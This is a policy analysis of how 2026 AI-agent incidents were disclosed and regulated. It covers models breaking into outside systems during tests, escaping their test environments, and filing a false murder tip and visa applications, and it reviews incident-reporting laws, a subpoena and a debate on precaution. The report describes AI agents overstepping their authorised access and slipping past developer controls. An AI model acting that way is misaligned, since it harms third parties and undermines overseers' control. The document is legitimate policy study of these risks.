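The other case involved the Philadelphia police. Anthropic had set Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July it filled in a form on a police website about unsolved murders, indicating that it might have information about one of them. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later. They then found it in the website's records, marked as spam.

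A filter caught the tip before any detective spent time on it. An incident report that records "no harm" can therefore describe a serious failure that someone else's precautions happened to stop. Anthropic said it was changing its training, and it suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations.

The table compares how long each disclosure took. It omits AISI's case, which a government tester found and published.

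| Incident | When it began | Who found it | When it became public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face break-in | 11 July | Hugging Face, by 16 July; OpenAI, 19 to 20 July | 16 July (Hugging Face) and 21 July (OpenAI) |
| Anthropic's first three break-ins | April (the earliest) | Anthropic, 24 July | 30 July |
| Anthropic's fourth break-in | January | Anthropic, August | 9 September |
| Visa applications | May | Anthropic, late September | 9 October |
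| False tip to police | 18 July | Anthropic, late September | 9 October |

Most of the delay in disclosure came before the companies knew what had happened. Anthropic told, or tried to tell, the affected organisations about the first three break-ins by its models within three days of finding them, but the earliest had happened three months before. The two organisations it reached at first had not noticed the break-ins. Only Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, and the public learned of that case within days.

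Meta also disclosed that its models had hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios, and Fortune reports that OpenAI released six reports of "unexpected or concerning" model behaviour in September. Later that month, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that the leading companies were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. California's governor, by contrast, has referred to dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped their tests and exploited outside systems. These counts probably differ so much because "incident" can mean anything from a suspicious log entry to a break-in.

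### Why California's law did not cover the break-in

California's SB 53 gives a developer of frontier models 15 days after discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The law recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

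- Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer in order to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

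Under the law, a catastrophic risk involves a single event that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage.

Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that California said the Hugging Face break-in did not meet the threshold for reporting. The break-in injured nobody and was far from a catastrophe, so it does not fit any of the first three categories.

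The fourth is more debatable. OpenAI's models did get around its controls, and the test was meant to measure their hacking ability, not to see whether they would escape. But the law also requires that the model deceive the developer, and an agent can slip past a barrier without deceiving anyone. The episode must also have revealed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's description of it as a warning shot supports the claim that it did, but a company's lawyers could easily argue the opposite.

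State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, thinks Newsom should have signed his earlier bill, SB 1047, instead of vetoing it in 2024. That bill would have given developers 72 hours to report an incident that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, including through a critical failure of their technical controls. It did not require anyone to have been hurt. The Hugging Face break-in would have fitted that definition much better, though OpenAI could still have disputed whether the risk had increased.

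With a high threshold, companies know they need not report every odd log entry, and a small state office does not have to sort through thousands of them. But as *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) explains, SB 53 was supposed to produce evidence that legislators could use to write later rules. A definition that excludes one of the most informative incidents of the law's first year works against that purpose.

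California has other sources of information. Large developers must regularly send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of how they assess catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, and the law protects employees who raise concerns about such risks. A summary might mention an escape like OpenAI's but would be a poor substitute for a prompt report with dates and logs.

### New York, Illinois and the European Union

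New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives large developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Singer and colleagues note that SB 53 inspired both this law and the one in Illinois. If New York's officials interpret their definition of a critical safety incident as narrowly as California's did, they will not receive reports of cases like the Hugging Face one, even with a shorter deadline.

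Both deadlines also start only when the company learns of the incident, so a prompt report in August of Anthropic's January break-in would not have been late under either law. Anthropic found the visa applications and the false tip in late September and told the agencies on 7 and 8 October. If either law had covered false forms, that might have met California's 15-day deadline but not New York's 72-hour one.

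Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027, and its annual audits begin a year later. An auditor with access to logs could find incidents that the company had missed or concealed, which a reporting duty alone cannot reveal. In a small-scale example, Anthropic found its fourth break-in only because it was preparing material for an outside reviewer.

The EU's AI Act defines a serious incident more broadly than SB 53 does. It includes death or serious harm to a person's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. Providers of high-risk AI systems normally have up to 15 days to report one, and less for the most serious cases. But this duty has little to apply to until the high-risk rules take effect. Under the July amendment, they will now start in December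 2027 for one group of systems and August 2028 for those built into products that other EU laws already regulate, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models already have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. Under the voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, the suggested deadline for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach is five days. This comes closest to covering the Hugging Face break-in. However, most of the activity came from a prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, and the EU's rules mainly concern models that companies put on the European market. Lawyers could argue about whether GPT-5.6 Sol's smaller part was enough to require a report.

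The amendment also makes the AI Office solely responsible for AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, so the office will receive the serious-incident reports about them. One office that receives reports from several companies is more likely to notice a pattern than 27 national authorities that each receive a few.

### The White House's reporting mandate

The first federal demand for reports came from the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force that President Trump had announced on 4 October. Its leaders responded to Anthropic's disclosure on 9 October with a statement that AI companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and repair the damage, and that this process "is not optional". Curi and colleagues point out that the statement did not explain what would happen to companies that did not comply.

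The statement also cited no law that creates the duty, only a memorandum of understanding with the leading AI companies. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that Trump has called the accord he signed with the companies' chief executives "morally binding". NHTSA's crash-reporting order, by contrast, has deadlines and daily fines.

The demand carries no penalty, but it could still influence companies that sell to the government or want its goodwill. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, calls the demand a rare attempt by this administration to exert more power over AI developers. Its vagueness may be a bigger problem than its lack of penalties. The statement did not define "incident", so a cautious company could send the government thousands of trivial reports while a less cautious one sent none, and both could say they had complied.

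The task force held its first official meeting on 15 October and did not discuss any new laws or rules. It commissioned a report on AI risks from the president's science advisers and assigned Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, to build a system for companies to warn the government of breaches and hacks. Its charter gives it 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to settle how the government should handle AI.

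### The FTC's investigation

The FTC has the legal power that the task force's statement lacked. On 14 October it sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil investigative demands, a kind of subpoena, each more than 50 pages long. According to Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, the demands cover documents about security incidents, safeguards and privacy, as well as marketing materials. The agency also planned to question other AI organisations. Later in October it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said people at other AI companies had received similar demands. The investigation continues, and the FTC has not accused either company of breaking the law over these incidents.

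The request for marketing materials suggests the FTC is considering a deception case. Unfairness would be harder to prove, because the agency would have to show substantial injury to consumers, and most of the known harm fell on a few organisations during tests. To show deception, the agency could compare what the companies told customers about safety with what their staff wrote to each other at the time. OpenAI's late-May warning signs could become important if the company made reassuring public claims about its controls in June.

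These demands are part of an investigation that could end in a lawsuit, unlike the FTC's study of companion chatbots. In June Ferguson wanted to avoid learning about the chatbot market through enforcement, but four months later his agency was using its enforcement powers to learn about AI agents. The agents' logs record what happened, which may explain some of the difference.

### California's order and proposals

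Newsom responded to the summer's incidents with an executive order on 18 September. He convened four outside experts and told agencies to speed up implementation of two recently signed laws, one on independent organisations that verify AI systems and one creating a state register of AI auditors. Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, notes that Newsom had vetoed tougher rules two years earlier.

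The resulting report came out on 18 November. Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) summarises its main recommendations:

- The state, and not the companies, should set baseline safety standards.
- Independent testers should check models during training, development and use.
- Companies should have to report more kinds of safety incident.
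- The state should be able to order the immediate shutdown of a model in an emergency.
- The state should be able to limit the use of AI to design its own successors.

The incidents most directly support the recommendation to widen reporting. SB 53 did not cover a case that California's government now cites as a reason for new rules, and a broader definition would fix this with little burden on anyone. The incidents are weaker evidence for limits on AI that designs its successors, because none involved a model designing its successor. Supporters of those limits have to rely on arguments about future risks.

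The shutdown power might have helped if agents were still attacking outside systems when the state found out. But the break-ins by Anthropic's models had ended months before Anthropic knew about them, and Hugging Face had stopped the intrusion into its systems before OpenAI made the connection. A state can order a shutdown only if someone tells it in time, so the power would depend on better monitoring and faster reports.

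These are recommendations, and most would probably need new legislation. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so his successor and the legislature will decide whether to adopt them.

### Why a company might keep quiet

Anthropic could probably have kept its models' break-ins secret for a long time. The first organisations it contacted had noticed nothing, the Philadelphia police did not know about the false tip, and the State Department had not traced the visa applications to an AI model, as far as anyone has said. After disclosing, the company received a White House rebuke, an FTC subpoena and weeks of bad publicity, while a competitor that never searched its logs would have had nothing to disclose.

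A simple calculation shows how strong the temptation can be. Suppose a company expects disclosure to cost it $20 million in legal fees and lost business. If it stays silent and the incident comes out anyway, the cost rises to $100 million. A company that cares only about money will then stay silent whenever it puts the chance of exposure below 20 per cent:

$20 million ÷ $100 million = 0.20

If a company has only a 5 per cent chance of being caught, getting caught would have to cost it $400 million before honesty became cheaper. SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation. Lawsuits and lost trust can cost far more than the fine, but only if the company is caught.

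Real companies also have other reasons to disclose. Employees may leak, outside testing firms hold copies of some records, and staff may think victims deserve to know. OpenAI had less choice than Anthropic because Hugging Face had already announced the break-in and was investigating it.

It is also unclear whether disclosure caused the subpoenas. The FTC sent its first demands to the two companies that had disclosed the most, which is consistent with that explanation. But CBS News reports that the investigation began in the summer, before most of the disclosures, and Meta was not named as a recipient although it had also disclosed break-ins. The many lawsuits OpenAI faced over ChatGPT may also have drawn the FTC's attention. Two subpoenas are only anecdotal evidence that disclosure invites investigation, but companies may act on that conclusion even if it is wrong.

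### Safe harbours and penalties for late reports

A safe harbour would protect a company from some penalties if it reported an incident promptly and fully. The best argument for one is that disclosure helps people outside the disclosing company. Anthropic searched its records because OpenAI had published its disclosure, and three organisations could then repair their systems. OpenAI received none of that benefit but bore the burden of going public, so companies left to themselves will disclose too little.

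NASA's confidential reporting scheme for American aviation offers a model. A pilot who unintentionally breaks a rule and reports it within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, but the protection does not cover accidents, crimes or deliberate violations. Unlike NASA's scheme, the federal AI mandate does not separate the people who receive reports from the people who punish. Ferguson helps lead the task force that demands immediate reports and also heads the agency investigating two of the companies that might make them. A company's lawyers would probably advise it to tell such a task force as little as possible.

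Opponents can answer that a safe harbour might protect careless companies. A developer could run dangerous tests with poor controls, report each incident, and never pay for the damage. Victims would have good reason to object if that protection also blocked their lawsuits. A company that had ignored warnings for weeks would get the same treatment as one that had taken every precaution. A narrower safe harbour could stop regulators from using a company's own report to impose a fine, while still letting victims sue and regulators punish recklessness that they can prove from other evidence.

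The first argument for penalising late reports is that delay leaves victims exposed, even when the developer has already fixed its own problem. An organisation cannot change stolen passwords if it does not know that a model has taken them, and the police cannot discard a false tip from a model if they think a person sent it. Europe's privacy law has long given companies 72 hours to notify the authorities of most breaches of personal data, so a short deadline is practical. Regulators can also enforce a deadline without proving how much harm an incident did.

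The main objection to a deadline that runs from the discovery of an incident is that it discourages companies from looking for incidents. Under a strict rule, Anthropic, which reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts, would have had to meet a deadline for each incident it found, while a developer that never reviewed its transcripts would have had none to meet. Short deadlines also produce first reports with little detail. OpenAI, for example, needed five weeks to work out most of what its agents had done. A law could address this by requiring a brief notice within days and a full account later.

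The two policies can work together. A company that told victims and regulators within a few days would receive limited protection, while one that concealed an incident would face a fine large enough to make up for the low chance of being caught. Neither policy would help with incidents that nobody has found. To address those, the law would also have to make developers keep logs of what their agents do, search them regularly, and let an independent auditor repeat the search on a sample. Illinois may come closest to this when its audits begin in 2028, if the auditors can read the logs themselves.

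## Acting too early and acting too late: the cases compared

The US government took 16 years to put a mild warning label on cigarette packs. Italy blocked ChatGPT ten days after a software fault, with far less evidence that the product hurt anyone. The table compares the eight cases. Each waiting time starts from a prominent public warning, and the choice of warning is partly a judgement because somebody had usually complained earlier.

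| Case | Evidence at first action | From warning to binding rule | Kind of action | Reversible? | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cigarettes | Large studies and an expert committee | 16 years | Pack warning; product rules only in 2009 | Yes | Tobacco control prevented about 8 million early deaths by 2012, on one estimate |
| Social media in the US | Surveys, a natural experiment, trials in adults | 2 years from the 2023 advisory to the first label law | Advisories, labels, limits on features, lawsuits | Mostly | Courts blocked some laws; Meta settled with 47 states |
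| Australia's age limit | Much the same research | 2½ years from the same advisory | Age limit | Yes, by repeal | Fewer accounts, but little change in use or wellbeing |
| Companion chatbots | A few lawsuits and transcripts | 13 months to New York's law | Suicide protocols and reminders | Yes | Effect on suicides unknown |
| Chatbot test reports | Staged tests | No rule based on tests alone | Official letters; a vetoed bill | Not applicable | Some fixes by companies |
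| Emergency orders | Regulators' own checks, press reports, public images | 10 days for ChatGPT; about 2 weeks for Grok | Temporary blocks | Yes, if the company cooperates | Most services returned with changes |
| Driverless cars | Crash reports | About 2 years from investigation to Autopilot recall | Reporting duty, then recall | Yes, by software update | Regulator reviewing whether the fix worked |
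| AI agents in 2026 | Company logs | No new rule after nearly 5 months | Demands for reports; subpoenas | Yes | Investigation continues |

Legal powers explain more of the difference in how quickly regulators acted than the quality of their evidence does. Regulators with better evidence did not act faster. Italy's privacy regulator and the American car regulator already had laws they could use, whereas Congress replaced the FTC's cigarette warning with a weaker one and the Supreme Court ruled that the FDA had no authority over tobacco. Italy's regulator also benefited from being able to rely on breaches of privacy law, which did not require proof of injury.

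Companies held much of the best evidence in nearly every case, including tobacco companies' nicotine research and chatbot conversation logs. Car crashes are a partial exception because NHTSA ordered companies to report them.

The cases differ in whether anyone will learn if the decision was right. Before its age limit began, Australia arranged to measure the limit's effects, whereas California's chatbot law will produce too little data to show whether it prevents suicides. Only in the cigarette case is the answer clear, and there governments failed to act in time on a real harm. But cigarettes are famous partly because the early warnings were correct, so that case alone is poor evidence that governments should always act sooner.

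### How often alarms prove false

*Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007) is the best-known attempt to count false alarms. Its aim was to test the common objection that precautionary rules will lead regulators to restrict many things that turn out to be harmless. Hansen and Tickner gave a fuller account for the European Environment Agency in *The precautionary principle and false alarms* (2013).

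The researchers looked for cases that somebody had already called a false alarm. They searched publications and websites for terms such as "health scares" and "over-regulation", and interviewed people from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks, which produced 88 cases. They then compared each claim with reviews by international scientific bodies, or with national reviews and journal articles where no international review existed.

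To count as a regulatory false alarm, a case had to meet two conditions. Authorities must have taken measures against the suspected risk, and later evidence must have given at least "high confidence", which starts at 67 per cent, that the risk did not exist. The cases in their published list divide as follows:

| Classification | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
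| The evidence is still unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones and brain tumours |
| Nobody regulated it | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics had looked at only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk would increase another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

The four false alarms had little in common. One was about saccharin, a sweetener that causes bladder cancer in rats. The United States required a cancer warning on it in 1977, but scientists later concluded that it does not affect humans in the same way. Another was about food irradiation, which kills bacteria. American regulators held it back long after reviews had found irradiated food safe to eat. In a third case, the agriculture department had farmers plant extra maize in 1971 because it expected a crop disease to do as much damage as the year before.

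The fourth case was the most costly. In January 1976, twelve soldiers at an army base in New Jersey fell ill with a flu strain that resembled the 1918 pandemic strain, and one died. President Gerald Ford decided to vaccinate the whole population. By December, about 40 million people had received the vaccine. Officials stopped the programme that month because of 107 reported cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease, including six deaths. The epidemic never came, but Hansen and Tickner still consider the decision defensible, given what scientists knew and how many people a real pandemic could have killed.

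Four of the review's 88 cases, or 4.5 per cent, were false alarms. This is not the rate at which precautionary rules prove needless, because the cases are a collection of complaints and not a sample of all such rules. The share also depends heavily on the unsettled cases, which cannot be counted as successes. Without them, there are 28 real risks and four false alarms, so one in eight was false. If all 32 unsettled cases had led to regulation and later proved harmless, the share would be 36 out of 64, or 56 per cent.

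In *Regulatory False Positives*, Cox (2007) argued that the researchers had also been too quick to call risks real. He objected that they had treated deliberately cautious regulatory assumptions as true values and had treated disputed statistical associations as proven causes. Such criteria would hide false alarms even if there were many. This objection gets some support from the list, which counts the flavour enhancer monosodium glutamate as a real risk although the FDA classes it as generally recognised as safe.

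The Scientific Alliance, a British group critical of precautionary regulation, made a different complaint in an article published by Cambridge Network, arguing that the definition leaves out scares that did damage without any regulation. The article wrongly says the review treated the MMR vaccine as an unsettled case, but the MMR scare is still a good example. No government banned the vaccine, but frightened parents refused it and vaccination rates fell in Britain. A regulator's mistaken advisory about a chatbot could likewise do harm without binding anybody, if it frightened people away from a product that helped them.

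Hansen and Tickner conclude that fear of false alarms should not stop governments from taking precautions. Their count gives weaker support for acting on incident reports alone, because many of the regulators it covers had waited for laboratory studies or expert reviews. Regulators who acted on less evidence would probably make more mistakes.

### Vaping in 2019 and children's advertising in 1978

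Sometimes the harm is real but regulators suspect the wrong product. In the summer of 2019, American hospitals began admitting many people, most of them young, with severe lung injuries after vaping. By mid-January 2020 there had been 2,668 such patients. Early case reports could not separate the possible causes, because many patients had vaped both nicotine and THC, the main intoxicating substance in cannabis.

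The evidence soon pointed to THC products. Of the 2,022 patients whose products were known, 82 per cent reported using THC and 14 per cent nicotine alone. The New Daily (2019) reported in November that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency, had tested lung fluid from 29 patients and found vitamin E acetate in every sample. Illicit sellers used this oil to disguise diluted THC. Benjamin Blount and colleagues then found the oil in 48 of 51 patients and in none of 99 healthy people, a comparison group that the case reports lacked. CDC's *Outbreak of Lung Injury Associated with the Use of E-Cigarette, or Vaping* (2020) linked most cases to THC products, particularly ones from friends, family or dealers.

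By then governments had acted against nicotine. Massachusetts temporarily banned the sale of all vaping products in September 2019, and several states took action against flavoured ones. Contemporary Pediatrics' *EVALI cases linked to illicit THC cartridges* (2020) attributes bans on flavoured products and the higher minimum age of 21 for buying tobacco to the outbreak.

*Safer Solutions*, by the R Street Institute, a think tank critical of the bans, cites a Yale researcher who judged that such restrictions "targeted the wrong behavior" if they were meant to prevent the lung injuries. It adds that even after the cause was known, more Americans wrongly believed that nicotine vapes were at least as harmful as cigarettes. That belief could itself cause deaths if it kept smokers from switching.

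The flavour rules still had some justification, because teenagers were also taking up nicotine vaping in large numbers. CSP Daily News' *CDC Further Links Vape Illnesses to Thickening Agent* reports that the CDC called this a distinct problem from the lung injuries. The FDA announced its own action against flavoured cartridges in January 2020, when the additive was already the main suspect in the injuries. Officials can justify a rule against flavours by teenage nicotine use, but not by the lung injuries. If they don't separate the two reasons, it is also harder to know when the rule has achieved its purpose.

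A regulator that acts early can also lose the power to act later. In 1978 the FTC proposed limits on television advertising of sugary foods during children's programmes. The Washington Post mocked the agency as a "great national nanny" (Techdirt, *The FTC's National Nanny Returns*, 2026), and in 1980 Congress barred it from using unfairness as the basis for a rule on children's advertising. The agency dropped the plan in 1981. Its staff still considered advertising to young children a legitimate concern but could not find a workable remedy.

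Nobody had shown that the advertisements were harmless, so this case doesn't meet Hansen and Tickner's definition of a false alarm. It was still a failure, because the FTC proposed a broad rule it could not defend politically, and the limits Congress set in response outlasted the dispute.

In the Techdirt opinion piece, Keith Fentonmiller argues that the FTC is repeating the mistake with AI. In July 2026 the agency proposed a policy statement under which developers would probably be deceiving consumers if they steered a chatbot towards goals other than accuracy without saying so. Fentonmiller objects that the proposal does not identify one false advertisement or deceived consumer. The parallel is imperfect, since a policy statement does not ban anything by itself. But the proposal is hard to reconcile with Ferguson's caution a month earlier, when he wanted company data before acting on companion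 chatbots.

### A rule for deciding when to act

Decision theory offers a simple way to compare the two kinds of mistake. Let *p* be the probability that the harm is real, *L* the loss that action would prevent if it is, and *C* the cost of acting needlessly. Acting is better than doing nothing when:

*p* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *C*

The left side is the expected benefit of acting, and the right side is the expected cost of a false alarm. Rearranging gives the lowest probability at which action is worthwhile:

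*p* > *C* / (*L* + *C*)

Suppose a chatbot gives its users benefits worth $750 million a year. If the suspected harm is real, it costs them $1,250 million a year. A reporting duty would cost companies $2 million and lead to fixes that prevent $50 million of the harm. A ban would prevent all of the harm but also eliminate all of the benefits. *L* has to be the net gain, because acting still has a cost when the harm is real.

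| | Reporting duty | Ban |
|---|---|---|
| Harm prevented, if it is real | $50 million | $1,250 million |
| Cost of a needless measure (*C*) | $2 million | $750 million |
| Net loss prevented (*L*) | $48 million | $500 million |
| Lowest probability that justifies it | 2 ÷ 50 = 4% | 750 ÷ 1,250 = 60% |

If the regulator thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the harm is real, the reporting duty easily passes and the ban fails. By this rule, Venning went too far in saying that anecdotes which are wrong two-thirds of the time cannot justify any regulatory action. Later work verified 37 per cent of his less convincing reports. At that probability, a measure is worthwhile if *L* is at least 0.63 ÷ 0.37 (about 1.7) times *C*, and many reporting duties would meet that condition.

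The rule compares a measure only with doing nothing, so a measure can pass even when another measure would be better. At a probability of 62 per cent, the ban has an expected gain of $25 million, while the reporting duty has an expected gain of $29 million.

The numbers are harder to defend than the arithmetic. An official has to estimate the value of a lonely person's conversations with a chatbot and weigh it against another person's death, and a ban benefits some people at the expense of others. *C* should also include effects on future products. Gans, an economist who has written about AI adoption, cites a study by Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo in which patenting on medical implants fell by 35 per cent after a potential extension of product liability. The FTC's experience in 1978 suggests including the risk that legislators will take away one of the regulator's powers.

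The rule is least helpful for catastrophes. If *L* is $1 trillion and *C* is $1 billion, any probability above about 0.1 per cent justifies action. An expert who puts the risk at 1 per cent and another who puts it at 0.001 per cent will reach opposite conclusions, with no data to settle the disagreement. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, whom Casper and colleagues quote, argue that estimates of the risk from human-level AI are not meaningful for this reason. But a government that refuses to choose a number still has to decide whether to act, because doing nothing means accepting some level of risk.

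### Waiting, and mistakes that cannot be undone

The simple rule treats the decision as final, but a regulator can often wait, learn more and decide again. Whether waiting helps depends on where the new evidence will come from. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, compares two possibilities. In "lab learning", researchers can discover the harm before people use the product widely. In learning by doing, people discover the harm only by using the product, and wider use makes discovery more likely.

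Gans's model has two periods. AI brings a benefit *b* in each period and, if it is harmful, damage *d*, which is larger than *b*. Future gains count for slightly less than present ones, so they are multiplied by *δ*, a number below 1. Suppose the regulator allows full use in the first period. If the product is harmful, the damage becomes visible and the regulator withdraws it. Otherwise, use continues. The expected value of allowing it is:

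*b* − *pd* + *δ*(1 − *p*)*b*

This is positive when *p* is below (1 + *δ*)*b* / (*d* + *δb*). (Gans's January 2024 draft has a minus sign in the denominator, but the plus sign follows from its own equation.) With the chatbot figures above and *δ* = 0.9, the limit is 1,425 ÷ 1,925, or 74 per cent. If the regulator could not learn from a trial, it would ban the chatbot at any probability above 60 per cent. At 70 per cent, allowing the chatbot loses an expected $125 million in the first year, but the chance of discovering that it is safe is worth $202.5 million, so a trial year is worthwhile.

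The answer changes if people cannot easily stop using the technology once they have adopted it. An optimistic regulator should then delay some adoption until more evidence arrives, regardless of how that evidence is produced. A pessimistic regulator may still want to allow limited use if that is the only way to learn. Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, whose work Gans is answering, make a stronger case for delay because they assume that evidence arrives with time, whether or not anyone uses the product.

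Learning by doing suits companion chatbots better, since no laboratory can reproduce a year of nightly conversations. But Gans's calculation assumes that harm becomes visible quickly, which use alone does not guarantee. Millions of people smoked for decades before researchers did the studies, and nobody can yet connect chatbot records with death records. A regulator that allows a product in order to learn about it but collects no data takes the risk and learns little.

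Withdrawing a product also does not always undo its harm. OpenAI can replace a model overnight, but that would not bring back a person who died while the model was in use. Gans's $125 million loss would fall on particular people, who may not have agreed to take part in the trial.

Inaction can be hard to reverse as well. Bommasani and colleagues give the example of the early internet, whose designers built it for a small community whose members trusted one another. In 1988 a student's program spread out of control and compromised between 5 and 10 per cent of connected computers within a day. Officials prosecuted the student, but the network's insecure foundations remained, and they were very difficult to replace by the time it became commercial. AI agents could create a similar problem if companies build them into banking and government systems before anyone agrees on how to identify or stop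 them.

Regulators can sometimes prepare to act without committing themselves. During the swine flu debate, one adviser suggested making the vaccine and storing it until an epidemic appeared. Others thought distribution would take too long, as it had in 1957, and the committee hardly discussed the idea. Stockpiling would have avoided most of the injuries. An AI regulator could write an emergency order in advance, decide what evidence would trigger it and make sure the regulator had the legal power to issue the order.

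### The dispute over "evidence-based AI policy"

Almost everyone in AI policy claims to favour evidence, so the dispute is about how much a government needs before it acts. In a 2024 article, Bommasani and 16 co-authors argued that a "highly committal" policy should meet a high evidentiary standard. They wanted researchers to measure marginal risk, the risk that AI adds beyond that of older tools such as search engines. A chatbot that repeats dangerous instructions from the first page of search results adds less risk than one that explains how to make them work.

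Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, used the same idea to argue for more restraint. He wanted governments to rely on existing regulation until they understood the marginal risks. This approach avoids restricting useful products because of speculative fears, and existing laws on fraud, negligence and deception already cover many harms. But measuring marginal risk requires information that companies may have no reason to collect or share.

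Casper and colleagues respond that the available evidence is biased towards harms that are easy to measure, such as openly offensive replies, and away from slower social effects. Past experience can also be falsely reassuring. The space shuttle Challenger had completed nine flights before it broke apart in 1986. From that record alone, its failure rate could have been as high as 28 per cent, by the same arithmetic that applies to a chatbot that passes every test.

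The people who produce the evidence may have interests of their own. Casper and colleagues point out that most computer science professors in one study had taken money from or worked for large technology companies. They also found that five of the 2024 article's 17 authors had undisclosed links to companies. A note added later acknowledged that some affiliations were missing but did not list them. Readers should have known about these links, but the links do not show that the article's argument is wrong.

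Evidence from public consultations suggests that industry's control over information is incomplete. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) studied 2,664 comments on 40 American AI proposals and requests for information. For comments of the same length, businesses cited less evidence than other groups, while universities, governments and civil society organisations cited significantly more research and legal sources. But the study did not assess the quality of the sources or whether officials used them, and people outside a company cannot cite its unpublished logs.

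Casper and colleagues conclude from this bias that a lack of evidence can be a reason to regulate. They accept that it may justify postponing a substantive rule, such as a ban on certain uses, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules, because these produce the missing evidence. They list 15 such measures, including registration of frontier models, outside risk assessments, whistleblower protection and incident reporting. By their count in February 2025, the EU had fully adopted nine and the US federal government one. Several American states have since passed laws that include some of the others.

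One argument for requiring companies to document risks is that they currently have a legal reason not to. Lawyers often advise staff not to record possible dangers, since a victim's lawyer could later show the document to a jury. A company that investigates a risk can therefore end up worse off in court than one that never looked. A duty to document risks would remove some of the advantage of not looking.

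Opponents reply that process rules cost more than they appear to, especially for small firms. *Position* (2026), which supports voluntary reporting on the energy use of open-source AI, sets out the objection that large laboratories can absorb the cost of measuring and reporting, while independent researchers and start-ups may give up. Even a voluntary standard can become compulsory in practice if funders or conferences expect it. The paper answers that rough estimates are good enough and that small teams can learn from what others disclose, but this answer is less convincing for a legal duty backed by fines.

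A fixed compliance cost burdens small companies more than large ones. If compliance costs $200,000 a year, that is 0.02 per cent of revenue for a company that earns $1 billion, and 10 per cent for one that earns $2 million. Casper and colleagues reply that the largest developers have already promised to do much of this work, but that does not help smaller companies. Legislators can exempt small firms, as New York does by applying its law only to developers with revenue above $500 million. Such an exemption makes sense for catastrophic risks from models that only rich companies can build, but it would be a poor design for companion chatbots, because a small company can run an app that harms teenagers.

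Critics also worry that paperwork will lead to heavier rules later. Casper and colleagues agree that this can happen but reply that those rules would be based on what legislators had learned, and that a democracy should not protect itself from information. This is a good answer if the information is accurate and complete. Legislators who see a count of incidents without knowing how widely a system is used could just as easily ban something harmless.

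Disclosure can also fail by producing documents that help no one. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) finds that laws on disclosing AI training data imply several protections that the required disclosures do not deliver. A process rule should therefore name the decision it is meant to inform and require the data needed to make it.

The two sides agree on more than it appears. By 2025 Bommasani and colleagues were recommending incident reporting, outside testing and whistleblower protection, all of which are on Casper and colleagues' list. They also warned against requirements that unfairly favour established companies. Both groups want stronger evidence for substantive rules than for process rules, and think governments should help produce it. Casado's position is further from both, because even a new reporting duty would depart from existing regulation.

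They still disagree about what to do when the possible harm is severe and may come without warning. Casper and colleagues fear that, under a high standard of proof, governments would not act until the disaster happened. The 2024 article proposed preparing a plan that matches possible findings with policy responses. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, pointed out during the debate over SB 1047 that this approach resembles "if-then commitments", under which a developer must add particular safeguards if a model shows a particular dangerous ability. People who disagree about whether the ability will ever appear can still agree on what should happen if it does.

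Such a plan moves the dispute from the rule to the test that triggers it. Transformer argued that it was too early to write specific triggers into law, because nobody knew well enough which abilities to look for or how to measure them. A developer that tests its own model also has a reason to find it just below the limit, so the government would need its own testers, or independent ones with a legal right to see the results.
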